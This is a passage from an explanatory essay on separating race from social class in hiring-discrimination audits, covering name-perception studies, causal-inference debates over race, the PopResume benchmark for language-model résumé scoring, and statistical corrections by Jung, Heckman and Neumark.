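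Butler and Homola used public records and commercial data on about 9.3 million voters with the same first names to find out what each name could have suggested about class and political influence. They combined income, education, home value and voting history into one score for each name. If legislators were responding to class or political influence, names with higher scores should have received more replies than lower-scoring names of the same race.

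The researchers calculated 15 correlations within racial groups between reply rates and either this score or party membership, and none was statistically significant. On average, these factors explained about 1% of the variation in reply rates between names, while race explained about 11%. Adding both factors to a statistical model of the replies left the racial gaps almost unchanged.

This is evidence that legislators were not using names to judge class. However, the data describe the people who have each name, while a legislator's decision would depend on the legislator's impression of them. Each name appeared in only 51 to 66 emails, so the reply rates are imprecise. An employer also has more reason than a legislator to care about a stranger's education.

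*Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination* (Abel and Burger, 2023) directly measured people's beliefs about names in a hiring experiment. The 1,500 American participants acted as employers, and over half had been involved in hiring before. For each of six first names, they estimated how many people out of ten with that name were Black, had a master's degree, and so on. They then chose between pairs of names and earned a small bonus whenever they picked the worker who had done better at typing up receipts.

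Participants expected someone they saw as Black to have 0.73 fewer years of education than someone they saw as White. They were also 29 points less likely to call someone responsible if they saw that person as Black. They expected Black workers to be about 25% less productive, but the actual difference among 2,400 people who had done the task was less than 9%.

Participants were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire someone they saw as Black than someone they saw as White. The gap was smaller when Abel and Burger compared choices in which participants held similar beliefs about the two workers:

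| Beliefs held constant | Hiring gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| Education | 24.6 |
| Traits such as responsibility and motivation | 20.3 |
| Education, age, productivity and traits together | 13.1 |

Beliefs about education therefore account for only about 5 of the 29.6 points in the gap, which suggests that people do act on what they infer about education from a name. Beliefs about traits explain more of the gap, but they may be racial stereotypes that have little to do with class.

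The experiment doesn't show how much class would matter in ordinary hiring, because participants saw only first names, while a real résumé usually states the applicant's education. Abel and Burger also did not assign beliefs at random. A participant who prefers White workers for other reasons might report a low opinion of Black names, and the analysis would then give too much weight to beliefs. But they did not ask about family wealth or upbringing, so the remaining 13.1 points could still include an effect of class.

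Abel and Burger also compared participants who saw the same pair of names but disagreed about the race of the people who had them. This comparison removes the effect of any impression of class that all participants share, and a gap of 15.8 points remained. That gap may still partly reflect class, because a participant who thinks a person named Jackson is probably Black may also think he is probably poor.

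Strong evidence shows that people infer class from names, but the evidence that this drives racial gaps in callbacks is weak. Most of the direct tests would have missed a moderate effect, so they don't rule out a role for class.

### Three ways to separate race from class

An auditor can choose Black and White names that suggest the same class, but the 2004 experiment shows how hard this is. Among its women's names, Carrie and Aisha are the closest match in mothers' education, and their callback rates were 13.1% and 2.2%. Meredith and Kenya are the next closest, with rates of 10.2% and 8.7%. The White name had the higher rate in both pairs, but the gaps are so different that a reliable estimate would need many more pairs.

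Even with more names, matching on mothers' education has two weaknesses. Black names from better-educated families are less likely to make readers think of a Black person, so matching weakens the signal of race. Gaddis suggests that a similarly weak signal may explain why a 2016 audit by Darolia and colleagues found no discrimination. They signalled race with Black last names and used first names that were generic or more common among White people. Matching also doesn't guarantee that readers will perceive the names as equal in class. If readers overestimate how poor Black people are, a Black name and a White name from equally educated families will still give different impressions of class.

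Another option is to indicate the applicant's class elsewhere in the résumé, for example through a college or an address, so that readers have less reason to guess it from the name. But the fifth survey by Crabtree and colleagues shows that stating a degree doesn't fully remove the difference in perceived class. An Ivy League degree came closest, but an audit that gave one to every applicant would measure discrimination among a small elite. Such a degree would also be a strange qualification for many of the entry-level jobs that Kline and colleagues studied.

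The third method is to use many names, measure the race and class each one suggests, and estimate the effects of both together in a statistical model. Butler and Homola did this with their voter data. The method uses the variety among names well, but it depends on measuring class accurately.

A poor measure of class can leave most of the effect of class in the estimate for race. Take the callback rates from the table of invented figures (10% and 8% for White names, 8.5% and 6.5% for Black names). Suppose that 80% of the White names in an audit are higher-class, but only 20% of the Black names are. The average callback rates are

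White: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 8% = 9.6%

Black: 0.2 × 8.5% + 0.8 × 6.5% = 6.9%

Of the 2.7-point gap, 1.5 points are due to race and 1.2 to class. An auditor who knew the class of every name could compare names of the same class and correctly find the 1.5 points due to race. But if the auditor's records put a quarter of the names of each type in the wrong class, comparing names with the same recorded class would give a gap of about 2.5 points. This is because 57% of the White names recorded as lower-class would really be higher-class, and 57% of the Black names recorded as higher-class would really be lower-class. The auditor would conclude that class explains only 0.2 points of the gap, rather than the actual 1.2.

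The same problem could affect any audit that uses mothers' education or voter records to stand in for what readers perceive. Crabtree and colleagues recommend testing names on people before using them in an experiment. An auditor could then choose names whose perceived class overlaps between the races, and use the survey answers in the statistical model. Crabtree and colleagues also note that some researchers would not want to remove class, because they see assumptions about class as part of how racial discrimination works.

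### Do language models infer class from names?

A language model learns from text in which names appear alongside jobs, schools and neighbourhoods, so it could easily learn to associate names with class. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, studied some other associations with names. They gave small models with publicly available weights a sentence with a blank, such as one about someone going to a 20th high school reunion, and asked which of two first names fitted better. They used 300,000 answers to estimate how the names' gender, age, popularity and association with White people affected the choice.

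The order of the names mattered most, because the models tended to choose whichever came first. Gender had the next largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models in the published results favoured women's names and popular names, and four favoured names that were more common in the 1980s than in the 2010s. Bhetwal and colleagues' estimates show that three models leaned towards names associated with White people and two leaned very slightly the other way, although they write that all the models leaned towards White-associated names.

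The study did not measure class, and choosing a name to fit a sentence is very different from choosing whom to interview. Many of the sentences also related to age, such as one about starting high school, which may be why age mattered so much. The results are still useful to auditors, because replacing a White name with a Black one can change more than race and class. Abel and Burger's participants, for example, thought people with Black names were about 6.5 years younger. If a hiring model favoured names that seemed older, an auditor could mistake this for a racial preference. Choosing Black and White names from the same birth years, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, reduces this risk.

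To test for class directly, researchers could ask a model the same questions that Abel and Burger asked people, such as how many people out of ten with a given name have a degree. They could then put the names on identical résumés and check whether the names that the model associates with less education also get lower scores, within each race and between races. The first step would show what the model can infer from a name, and the second whether that inference affects its scores. Researchers could also state the applicant's family background on some of the résumés. If this narrowed the gap between Black and White names, the model had probably been inferring class from the names.

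Testing a model this way would be easier than testing human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send only about 200 résumés with each woman's name, but a researcher can give a model thousands of résumés with each of several hundred names. The results for each name would be precise enough to reveal even a small effect of class. More résumés would not solve the problem of overlap, however. The researcher would still need enough Black and White names that the model associates with the same class but clearly with different races.

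## Is socioeconomic status a confounder or part of the effect of race?

Whether researchers should control for class when estimating racial discrimination depends on what they want to know. If they are asking how an employer or a model reacts to an applicant who seems Black, class is a second signal that they need to hold constant. If they are asking how race has affected the applicant's chances since birth, class is largely part of that effect, and holding it constant removes some of what they want to measure.

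### One gap, three readings

Suppose an employer interviews 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A researcher finds out what kind of family each applicant grew up in. Of the White applicants, 75% come from richer families, compared with 25% of the Black applicants. The interview rates are as follows:

| | Richer family | Poorer family | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | 21% | 30% |
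| Black | 29% | 17% | 20% |

The gap is 10 percentage points overall but only 4 points among applicants from similar families, so controlling for socioeconomic status (SES) removes 6 points. There are three ways to read those 6 points:

- The employer cares about class itself. Perhaps it likes unpaid internships, which richer applicants of both races are more likely to have done. It then penalises applicants by 4 points for seeming Black, and the other 6 points come from a preference about class that affects more Black applicants than White ones.
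- Black applicants come from poorer families because of how lenders, landlords, schools and earlier employers treated those families. Race has then lowered their chances by the full 10 points, including 6 points through their families' circumstances.
- The employer doesn't care about class but uses signs of it, such as the address, to guess race. Some or all of the 6 points are then a reaction to perceived race, which the SES control has hidden.

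The first two readings can both be true, because the first describes the employer and the second describes the applicants' lives. The first and third conflict about the employer, and the interview rates can't show which is right. An experiment that told the employer every applicant's race might, because addresses would then no longer help the employer guess race. If the employer still preferred applicants from richer addresses, the preference would have to be about something else, such as class. But stating race can itself change decisions. Gemma, the model that favoured White names, favoured Black applicants once their race was stated.

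### Why the timing of the measurement matters

The usual rule is to adjust for confounders but generally not for mediators (Ho 2025, *Regression adjustment for causal inference*). This rule is difficult to apply to socioeconomic status because it can be either.

An applicant's own income or education can't have influenced their race, so in a study of how race affects people over a lifetime, adult SES is a mediator. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes Kaufman and Cooper, who call such factors "downstream of the exposure in a racially stratified society".

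The parents' SES is harder to classify. It doesn't cause the child's race either, but the parents' race influences both the child's race and the parents' income. Parental income can therefore link a child's race to the child's job prospects even if nobody treats the child differently because of race, so *Relative Roles* treats SES at birth as a possible confounder.

This choice determines what the remaining 4 points mean. If SES is a confounder, they estimate the effect of race. That estimate may be too high if the researcher measured SES badly, or too low if some of the SES difference is an effect of race. If SES is a mediator, the 4 points estimate only the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through SES.

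In a study of perceived race, SES can be a confounder in the strict sense, because parents' class influences both an applicant's name and schooling. Assigning names to résumés at random removes this confounding, although readers may still infer class from the name.

### Making perceived race the cause

Statisticians usually define an effect as the difference between what would happen to the same person with and without a treatment. The treatment must therefore be something that could be changed, a requirement the statistician Paul Holland summed up as "no causation without manipulation". Race fits this definition badly because nobody can change an adult applicant's race, and almost everything else about the applicant came after it.

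Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the problem by studying the race that a decision-maker perceives. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A cause must be something that could change while the person or organisation under study stays otherwise the same.
2. An applicant's race can't change in this way, but an employer's perception of it can.
3. The study is then about the employer, and the treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race.
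4. The applicant's schooling, work history and class came before that moment, so a researcher can hold them constant.

On this view, the effect of perceived race is well defined. In the example, it is 4 points, provided the employer isn't using class to guess race.

The third step also rules out some controls. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places the start of treatment at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything measured later may be a result of that perception. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann 2019) describes a lawsuit in which an expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops by a North Carolina sheriff's office. The judge objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers had behaved towards the officer. But the officer had already seen the driver by then, so the driver's apparent ethnicity could have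 influenced both the encounter and the officer's record of it. Controlling for an interviewer's rating of an applicant's "communication skills" raises the same problem.

The approach answers a narrow question. Greiner and Rubin say that much depends on being willing to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". An employer that weighs unpaid internships heavily could pass their test even if few Black applicants could afford to take one.

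It also assumes that how a reader learns an applicant's race does not affect the decision. Gemma's reversal suggests this assumption can fail for language models, unless the names also conveyed something besides race.

### Studying one part of race at a time

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, point out that some elements of race, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, can change during a person's life. A researcher can pick a relevant element and either vary it or find people who differ in it. The effect of that element is well defined even if the effect of race as a whole is not. Because the element can change after birth, fewer of a person's other characteristics are consequences of it, so there is less risk of controlling for a mediator.

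Wasow and Sen (2025) call this a partial solution in a later lecture, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. They also give an example of why one element can't represent the whole bundle. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does, while in Guatemala, racial and ethnic categories matter more.

On this view a researcher doesn't have to decide whether a neighbourhood counts as part of race or class. They can change the address on otherwise identical applications and report its effect. This result is clear, but it doesn't divide the 6 points between race and class. Adding up the effects of separate elements wouldn't necessarily give the effect of race either, because one element can change how an employer interprets another. For example, an address in a Black neighbourhood may lead an employer to read an ambiguous name as Black.

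### The objection that nothing is left

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, argues that the search for an effect of "race alone" rests on a mistake about what race is. The title of the article refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop gives him a free newspaper. The argument runs as follows:

1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher needs two applicants who are the same in every relevant way except race.
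2. Race is not a bodily trait. It is a system of social categories that slavery, segregation and other practices created, and it still affects both people's lives and how others see them.
3. Readers therefore interpret the same qualification differently depending on the applicant's race.
4. If the researcher leaves those interpretations in place, the two applicants differ in more than race. If the researcher cancels them by supplying extra information, only outward signs such as skin colour remain, and those are not race.

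Kohler-Hausmann concludes that audits don't isolate the effect of race alone because "there is no such thing to measure".

A high school diploma shows why it is hard to separate race from socioeconomic status. Schools in Black neighbourhoods have often been worse, so an employer may value a Black applicant's diploma less. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly White school on both résumés, but that may prompt other assumptions about the Black applicant. An integrated school might seem neutral, but some cities have very few. Test scores don't solve the problem either, because they measure skills that depend on schooling. With each option, the researcher has to decide which of the employer's assumptions to remove.

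Kohler-Hausmann argues that audits are convincing evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. Calling a decision discriminatory is partly a moral judgement, so showing an effect isn't enough to justify it. A researcher could precisely measure an employer's tendency to reject people with freckles, but this would not be the same kind of wrong as racial discrimination.

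People can also agree about the size of an effect and disagree about whether it is discriminatory. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a chance of more than 36% if Harvard treated him as White and more than 95% if it treated him as African-American. Someone could accept those figures and still deny that the policy was discriminatory.

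Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu extended the argument to perceived race in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving other features relevant to a decision, so separating their effects is misguided. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* defends causal methods, arguing that what race is matters less to whether it can be manipulated than the critics suppose.

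The defence is persuasive for a simple audit. A researcher who swaps names at random makes a definite change and can measure its effect, whatever race turns out to be. If an employer values a diploma less because the name above it seems Black, that is part of the name's effect and belongs in the audit's estimate. The third premise therefore doesn't prevent researchers from measuring the total effect of a name.

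The objection is much stronger against the next step, in which the researcher tries to subtract the effect of class. Suppose an employer assumes that Black applicants grew up poor and rejects them for that reason. Two researchers could agree on every number in the study and still disagree about whether this is a reaction to class or a racial stereotype.

### Changing class instead of race

Epidemiologists face the same question when they compare the health of Black and White patients. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend an interpretation in which the hypothetical change is to a person's socioeconomic status, not their race.

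Their approach starts from the gap between Black and White people with the same SES. If SES really causes the differences between richer and poorer people of the same race, this adjusted gap has a practical meaning. It is the gap that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of SES as White people. In the example, 75% of Black applicants would then come from richer families, and their interview rate would be

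0.75 × 29% + 0.25 × 17% = 26%.

Equalising family background would shrink the gap by an estimated 6 points, from 10 to 4. We can interpret the estimate this way without deciding whether those 6 points are "really" about race.

How to interpret the adjusted gap also depends on when the researcher measured SES. Adjusting for childhood SES gives the gap that would remain if families had started out equal, while adjusting for adult SES gives the gap that would remain if people had reached equal positions by adulthood, however unequally they began. Different policies would bring about these two situations.

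This reading assumes that SES causes the differences within each race. If richer applicants do better only because they happen to live closer to the employer, giving poorer families more money would not help their children get interviews. Kohler-Hausmann also doubts that the relationship between race and the outcome would stay the same in a society with a radically different distribution of SES. If most Black applicants came from richer families, employers might stop associating Black names with poverty, and the remaining gap might be smaller than 4 points. This is a serious problem for predictions about a whole society, but much less of one for a scholarship scheme that helps a few hundred applicants.

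### Splitting the effect by route

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that operates through one chosen causal pathway. By estimating several of these effects, a researcher can report each part of a gap separately instead of choosing between a figure that includes class and one that excludes it. Yu and colleagues built PopResume, released in March 2026, to do this for models that score résumés.

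The full set has 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues took the race, gender, age, state and education of real workers aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 census survey. They estimated years of experience from a second survey and drew names from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools, and models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for the job.

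The definitions compare average scores under imagined changes. Let Y be the score and W all the features of a résumé that race may influence. For White compared with non-White applicants,

total effect = E[Y(White)] − E[Y(non-White)]

direct effect = E[Y(White, W as if non-White)] − E[Y(non-White)]

indirect effect = E[Y(White)] − E[Y(White, W as if non-White)]

where E means the average. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Yu and colleagues then split the indirect effect into one route through education and experience and another through name and address. These invented scores show the calculation:

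| Race | Education and experience typical of | Name and address typical of | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White | Non-White applicants | Non-White applicants | 60 |
| White | Non-White applicants | Non-White applicants | 61 |
| White | White applicants | Non-White applicants | 64 |
| White | Non-White applicants | White applicants | 62 |
| White | White applicants | White applicants | 66 |

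The total effect is 6 points, of which 1 is direct (61 − 60) and 5 are indirect. Changing education and experience adds 3 points if the name and address have not changed yet (64 − 61) and 4 points if they have (66 − 62). Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which is only a convention, and so attribute 3.5 points to the route through education and experience and 1.5 to the route through name and address.

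### What PopResume found for race

Yu and colleagues report their results for gender in the main text and those for race in an appendix. They tested four models on text résumés and four on images of résumés, with and without a photograph. This gave 120 combinations of model, résumé format, occupation and protected attribute, half of them for race. They looked for five patterns, and one combination can show several.

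| Pattern | Gender and race | Race only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in résumés without a photograph | 49 of 80 | 23 of 40 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | 2 of 60 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | 5 of 60 |
| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 | 5 of 60 |
| Effects through both routes | 53 of 120 | 26 of 60 |

The results for accountants show why splitting the effect can be useful. GPT-4o-mini gave White and non-White accountants almost the same average score, and the 0.1-point difference could be chance. But the effect through qualifications favoured White applicants by 1.2 points, and the effect through name and address favoured non-White applicants by 1.1. An auditor who compared only average scores would have missed both. With Llama 3.1 8B, White accountants had a total advantage of 0.7 points. They gained 2.4 points through qualifications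 but lost 1.3 through name and address and 0.4 through the direct effect.

The comparison groups Black and Asian applicants together as non-White, so these figures are weak evidence about Black applicants in particular. Among software developers, Llama's qualifications route favoured non-White applicants by 0.7 points, possibly because many Asian developers have advanced degrees.

### Who decides what counts as a qualification

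The split depends on which features the researcher assigns to each route. Yu and colleagues call their own assignment only one plausible choice. If an auditor moved education from the qualification route to the proxy route, much of the advantage that White accountants gained through qualifications would count as a proxy effect, even though the models' scores had not changed. An auditor who added languages to the résumés would have to decide where to put Marcus Jean-Baptiste's Haitian Creole, which is both a qualification and a proxy.

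An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses whether path-specific methods can address Kohler-Hausmann's objection. These methods allow for race affecting people through schools, jobs and neighbourhoods, but they still involve changing the race variable at the top of a causal diagram, and someone still has to decide which of the paths below it are "fair". US law has its own test for whether a qualification justifies a racial gap, which these methods don't apply.

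PopResume also makes an assumption about SES without measuring it, namely that family background is part of the effect of race. When Yu and colleagues study race, they treat only age and gender as confounders. Any other difference in education between White and non-White workers counts as an effect of race, including differences that come from their parents' income. This is a defensible way to study lifetime chances, but it works badly for immigrants. If a software developer earned a master's degree in India before moving to the United States, the degree isn't a result of how Americans treat Asian people.

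### Names without a racial signal

In PopResume, first names depend only on gender and age, so a Black woman of 30 is no more likely than a White woman of 30 to be called Lakisha. The only signals of race in the route through "name and address" are therefore the surname and the state.

This leaves out the part of a name that best separates Black from White Americans, although some surnames are informative by themselves. According to Wasow and Sen, about 90% of people named Washington and 75% of people named Jefferson are Black. The addresses also give only a state, which reveals much less than a ZIP code.

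Rewriting Marcus Jean-Baptiste's application in this format would replace Florida A&M with a fictional college, the clinic with a fictional employer, and Little Haiti with "FL". His surname and state would be the only direct clues left. A small effect along this route is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores racial cues in real applications, which can contain many more.

### What the "direct" effects measure

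Yu and colleagues report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph. They interpret this as models inferring race or gender from features such as names and education and then using that inference. Other experiments have shown that models can do this, but under these definitions it is an odd explanation for a direct effect. If a model infers race from a surname, the effect passes through the surname and so belongs to the name-and-address route.

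The true direct effect of race in these résumés should be zero. The models receive only the résumé, and under the rules that generate it, race affects its content only through education, experience, surname and state. Two applicants who match on those features and on age and gender will get résumés that differ only by chance. Yet 23 of the 40 estimates for race differ significantly from zero, when about two would be expected by chance.

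A likely reason is that the analysis uses coarser information than the models had. To keep their estimates stable, Yu and colleagues merged seven levels of education into three and all the states into four regions. They sorted surnames into Asian, Black, White and neutral, based on whether more than half of the people with the name belong to one group. Race can still predict the details lost within each category.

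For example, the middle education category includes both associate's and bachelor's degrees. Suppose that 80% of White applicants and 70% of non-White applicants in this category have a bachelor's degree, and that a model gives 5 extra points for one. White applicants will average 0.8 × 5 = 4 extra points and non-White applicants 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Because the analysis treats everyone in the category as equally educated, it will attribute the half-point difference to a direct effect of race, even though the model used only degrees.

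Most of the reported effects are small enough that coarse categories could plausibly explain them. Twenty of the 23 are below 0.7 points on the 100-point scale. Of all 23, 13 favour White applicants and 10 favour non-White applicants. The three larger effects, of 1.8 to 2.9 points in favour of non-White applicants, all come from Mistral 7B. Coarse categories could explain these only if Mistral reacts strongly to differences within a category. It might infer race from particular surnames, because a surname whose bearers are 55% White falls into the same category as one whose bearers are 98% White. The estimates can't separate that from a reaction to degrees or states.

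Photographs make a true direct effect possible because they show race in a way that the measured features don't capture. GPT-4o's estimated direct effects were all below 0.2 points without photographs, but with them it favoured non-White applicants by 0.4 to 0.9 points in four of the five occupations. Yu and colleagues caution that the artificial photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses.

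Yu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models with a known bias, which they suggest as future work. A simple test would replace the language model with a formula that gives points only for the exact degree. The formula's true direct effect is zero, so any direct effect in the results would come from the analysis itself. They could also avoid the coarse categories. Because they have the rules that generate the résumés, they could give a non-White applicant's résumé a surname drawn from White Americans, have the model score it again, and measure the surname's effect directly.

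## Separating race from candidate quality

Real applicants differ in education and experience as well as race, so a gap in selection rates may come from the decision-maker, from the applicants' qualifications or from both. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. If only a rating of 5 counted as success, Black applicants succeeded more often than White applicants. White applicants did better with a cutoff of 4, and the groups were almost equal with a cutoff of 3. These estimates were imprecise, but even exact ones would not have shown whether the model favoured one group or the groups differed in quality.

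### Controlling for qualifications

The traditional solution is to compare applicants who have the same qualifications. Researchers do this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the outcome changes with each feature while the other features stay the same:

chance of an interview = a + b × (Black) + c × (qualification)

The variable Black is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones, so b is the gap between Black and White applicants with the same qualifications. Researchers often interpret b as discrimination, but its size depends on which qualifications they include.

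*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a regression leaves out a relevant factor that affects the decision and is associated with race. Included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, occurs when the regression controls for something it shouldn't, such as a proxy for race or a requirement that has nothing to do with the job.

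An invented warehouse employer shows both errors. Every applicant has a 10% chance of an interview. A forklift licence, which the job needs, adds 30 percentage points. A high school diploma, which makes no difference to the work, adds 20. The employer never considers race. Of the White applicants, 60% have a licence and 80% have a diploma, compared with 40% and 50% of the Black applicants. Within each group, having one is unrelated to having the other. The interview rates are

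White: 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 44%

Black: 10 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 32%

| The regression controls for | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Licence | 6 |
| Licence and diploma | 0 |

White applicants have a 6-point advantage over equally capable applicants of other races because the employer rewards a diploma that is irrelevant to the job and that White applicants are more likely to have. Leaving the licence out of the controls doubles the estimated gap, and adding the diploma reduces it to zero.

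In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. Ayres pointed out that a regression controlling for diplomas would have hidden the harm at issue.

Zero is the right answer to the different question of whether the warehouse employer reacts to race itself. But Jung and colleagues note that included-variable bias can also conceal intentional discrimination. If a lender refuses loans in Black neighbourhoods to exclude Black borrowers, a regression that controls for neighbourhood will not detect the discrimination.

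Many features can't be neatly classified as signals of either race or candidate quality. For example, leaving Marcus Jean-Baptiste's Haitian Creole out of a measure of candidate quality omits a real qualification, but including it may hide a reaction to race.

To avoid an all-or-nothing choice, Jung and colleagues propose what they call risk-adjusted regression. Applied to hiring, it would have three steps:

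1. Use all the available information, including race, to predict how well each applicant would do the job.
2. Compare the interview rates of Black and White applicants with the same predicted performance, without controlling for anything else.
3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

In the warehouse example, only the licence predicts good work, so the diploma doesn't affect predicted performance, and the method gives the correct gap of 6 points. An ambiguous feature such as Creole would count only to the extent that it predicts performance.

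Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. In place of predicted performance, they used the estimated risk that a search would find a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people with the same estimated risk. These gaps were much larger than those from a regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

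The method is harder to use in hiring because it requires a clear measure of success, and job performance is usually measured by a manager's rating, which may be biased. Employers also observe performance only for the people they hire, so predictions for other applicants assume that they would have done as well as similar people who were hired.

### Judging decisions by their results

The economist Gary Becker suggested testing for discrimination by comparing outcomes after the decision. This outcome test doesn't require a list of relevant qualifications. If a lender demands more from Black applicants than from White ones, the Black borrowers it approves should repay more often. If an employer holds Black applicants to a higher standard, those it hires should perform better on average than its White employees.

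The test can find a double standard where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, White loan applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The lender approves everyone whose chance is at least 90%, whatever their race. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99% of the time, so the lender seems to have been stricter with Black applicants.

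With a small change to the example, the test misses a real double standard. Black applicants now have either a 95% or a 92% chance of repaying. The lender still approves White applicants at 90% but requires 94% from Black applicants. Borrowers in both groups repay 95% of the time, so the test finds nothing, even though the lender rejects Black applicants with a 92% chance of repaying and would accept White applicants with the same chance.

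The test fails in both cases because it averages over everyone the lender approved, while a double standard affects only the people near the cutoff. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. According to Jung and colleagues, it probably distorted outcome tests of policing in North Carolina.

### Holding the application fixed

A correspondence audit uses matched résumés, so differences in education or experience can't explain why an employer prefers one over another. The researcher doesn't have to measure candidate quality or decide which qualifications matter.

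Most audits use invented résumés, but Gaebler and colleagues adapted the method to the real applications from Texas. Each application included a résumé and answers from a recorded video interview, which the researchers transcribed. They removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with other clues such as a mention of a husband or of the applicant's ethnic background. They produced eight versions of each application, for men and women of four races, by inserting a new name and matching pronouns. They also inserted a university chosen at random from three large, diverse Texas universities with similar rankings, so that it could not act as a second signal of race.

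The eight models tested are now old, and the newest dates from early 2024. Most rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions of an application moderately higher than the White version. GPT-3.5 did so even when the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. But GPT-3.5 had selected White applicants more often at a cutoff of 4 in the original applications, so a raw comparison and a name swap can show opposite racial differences in the same model.

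### Equal averages, unequal spreads

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to perfectly matched résumés. Heckman concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

The objection concerns qualities that a résumé doesn't show, such as reliability. An employer interviews an applicant if the quality shown on the résumé plus the employer's impression of the unseen part reaches a certain bar. Suppose that employers' impressions of the unseen part are the same on average for groups A and B, but vary more for group B. The spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. If the impressions follow a bell curve, the share of applicants who pass is

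Φ((résumé quality − bar) / spread),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average.

| Résumés in the audit | Group A (spread 1) | Group B (spread 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | Φ(−1) = 16% | Φ(−0.67) = 25% |
| One unit above the bar | Φ(1) = 84% | Φ(0.67) = 75% |

Employers form unusually good and unusually bad impressions of what the résumé doesn't show more often for applicants in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé passes only if that impression is unusually good, and one with a strong résumé fails only if it is unusually bad. The audit therefore shows a 9-point gap in favour of group B with weak résumés and a 9-point gap in favour of group A with strong ones, even though employers have the same average opinion of the two groups and use the same bar in both cases.

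Such a gap would still be a reaction to group membership, since the résumés are identical. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, calls it "second-moment" statistical discrimination because it comes from beliefs about how much a group varies, not about its average. Neumark argues that researchers should separate it from ordinary discrimination because its size and direction depend on the quality of the résumés they send. Real applicants include strong and weak candidates, so a gap found with only strong or only weak résumés may not reflect how employers treat the whole pool.

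### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution requires an audit whose résumés vary in quality. A better résumé changes the pass rate less for a group with a wider spread of unobserved quality, so the size of the change reveals the spread.

Converting each pass rate in the table back into the number inside Φ gives −1 for weak résumés and 1 for strong ones in group A, and −0.67 and 0.67 in group B. The gain from a strong résumé is therefore 2 in group A and 1.33 in group B. If the improvement is worth the same in both groups, group B's spread must be 2 / 1.33 = 1.5 times as large as group A's. Multiplying group B's numbers by 1.5 gives −1 and 1, the same as for group A, so employers are not marking group B down.

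Now suppose employers mark group B down by half a unit. Its pass rates become Φ(−1.5 / 1.5) = 16% for weak résumés and Φ(0.5 / 1.5) = 63% for strong ones. An audit with only weak résumés would show a rate of 16% in both groups and fail to detect the penalty. With both kinds of résumé, group B's gain from weak to strong is still 1.33, so the estimated spread is still 1.5. Multiplying group B's values of −1 and 0.33 by this spread gives −1.5 and 0.5, each half a unit below the figure for group A.

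The correction assumes that employers use a single hiring threshold, that the unseen part of applicant quality follows a bell curve, and that employers value a better résumé equally in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an employer might give less credit for a Black applicant's diploma. Researchers can partly check it if the audit varies several qualifications, because a difference in the spread of unseen quality should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion.

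Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés helped White names more than Black ones. The ordinary estimate of the callback gap was 3 percentage points. After the correction, the penalty for a Black name was 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the sample and controls, but a wider spread in unobserved quality for Black names offset 2.8 to 6.2 points of it. The original audit may have understated how much employers penalized Black names.

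The corrected figures are much less certain than the original figure. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, rose from about 0.6 points to about 4. The difference in spread was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with no correction being needed.

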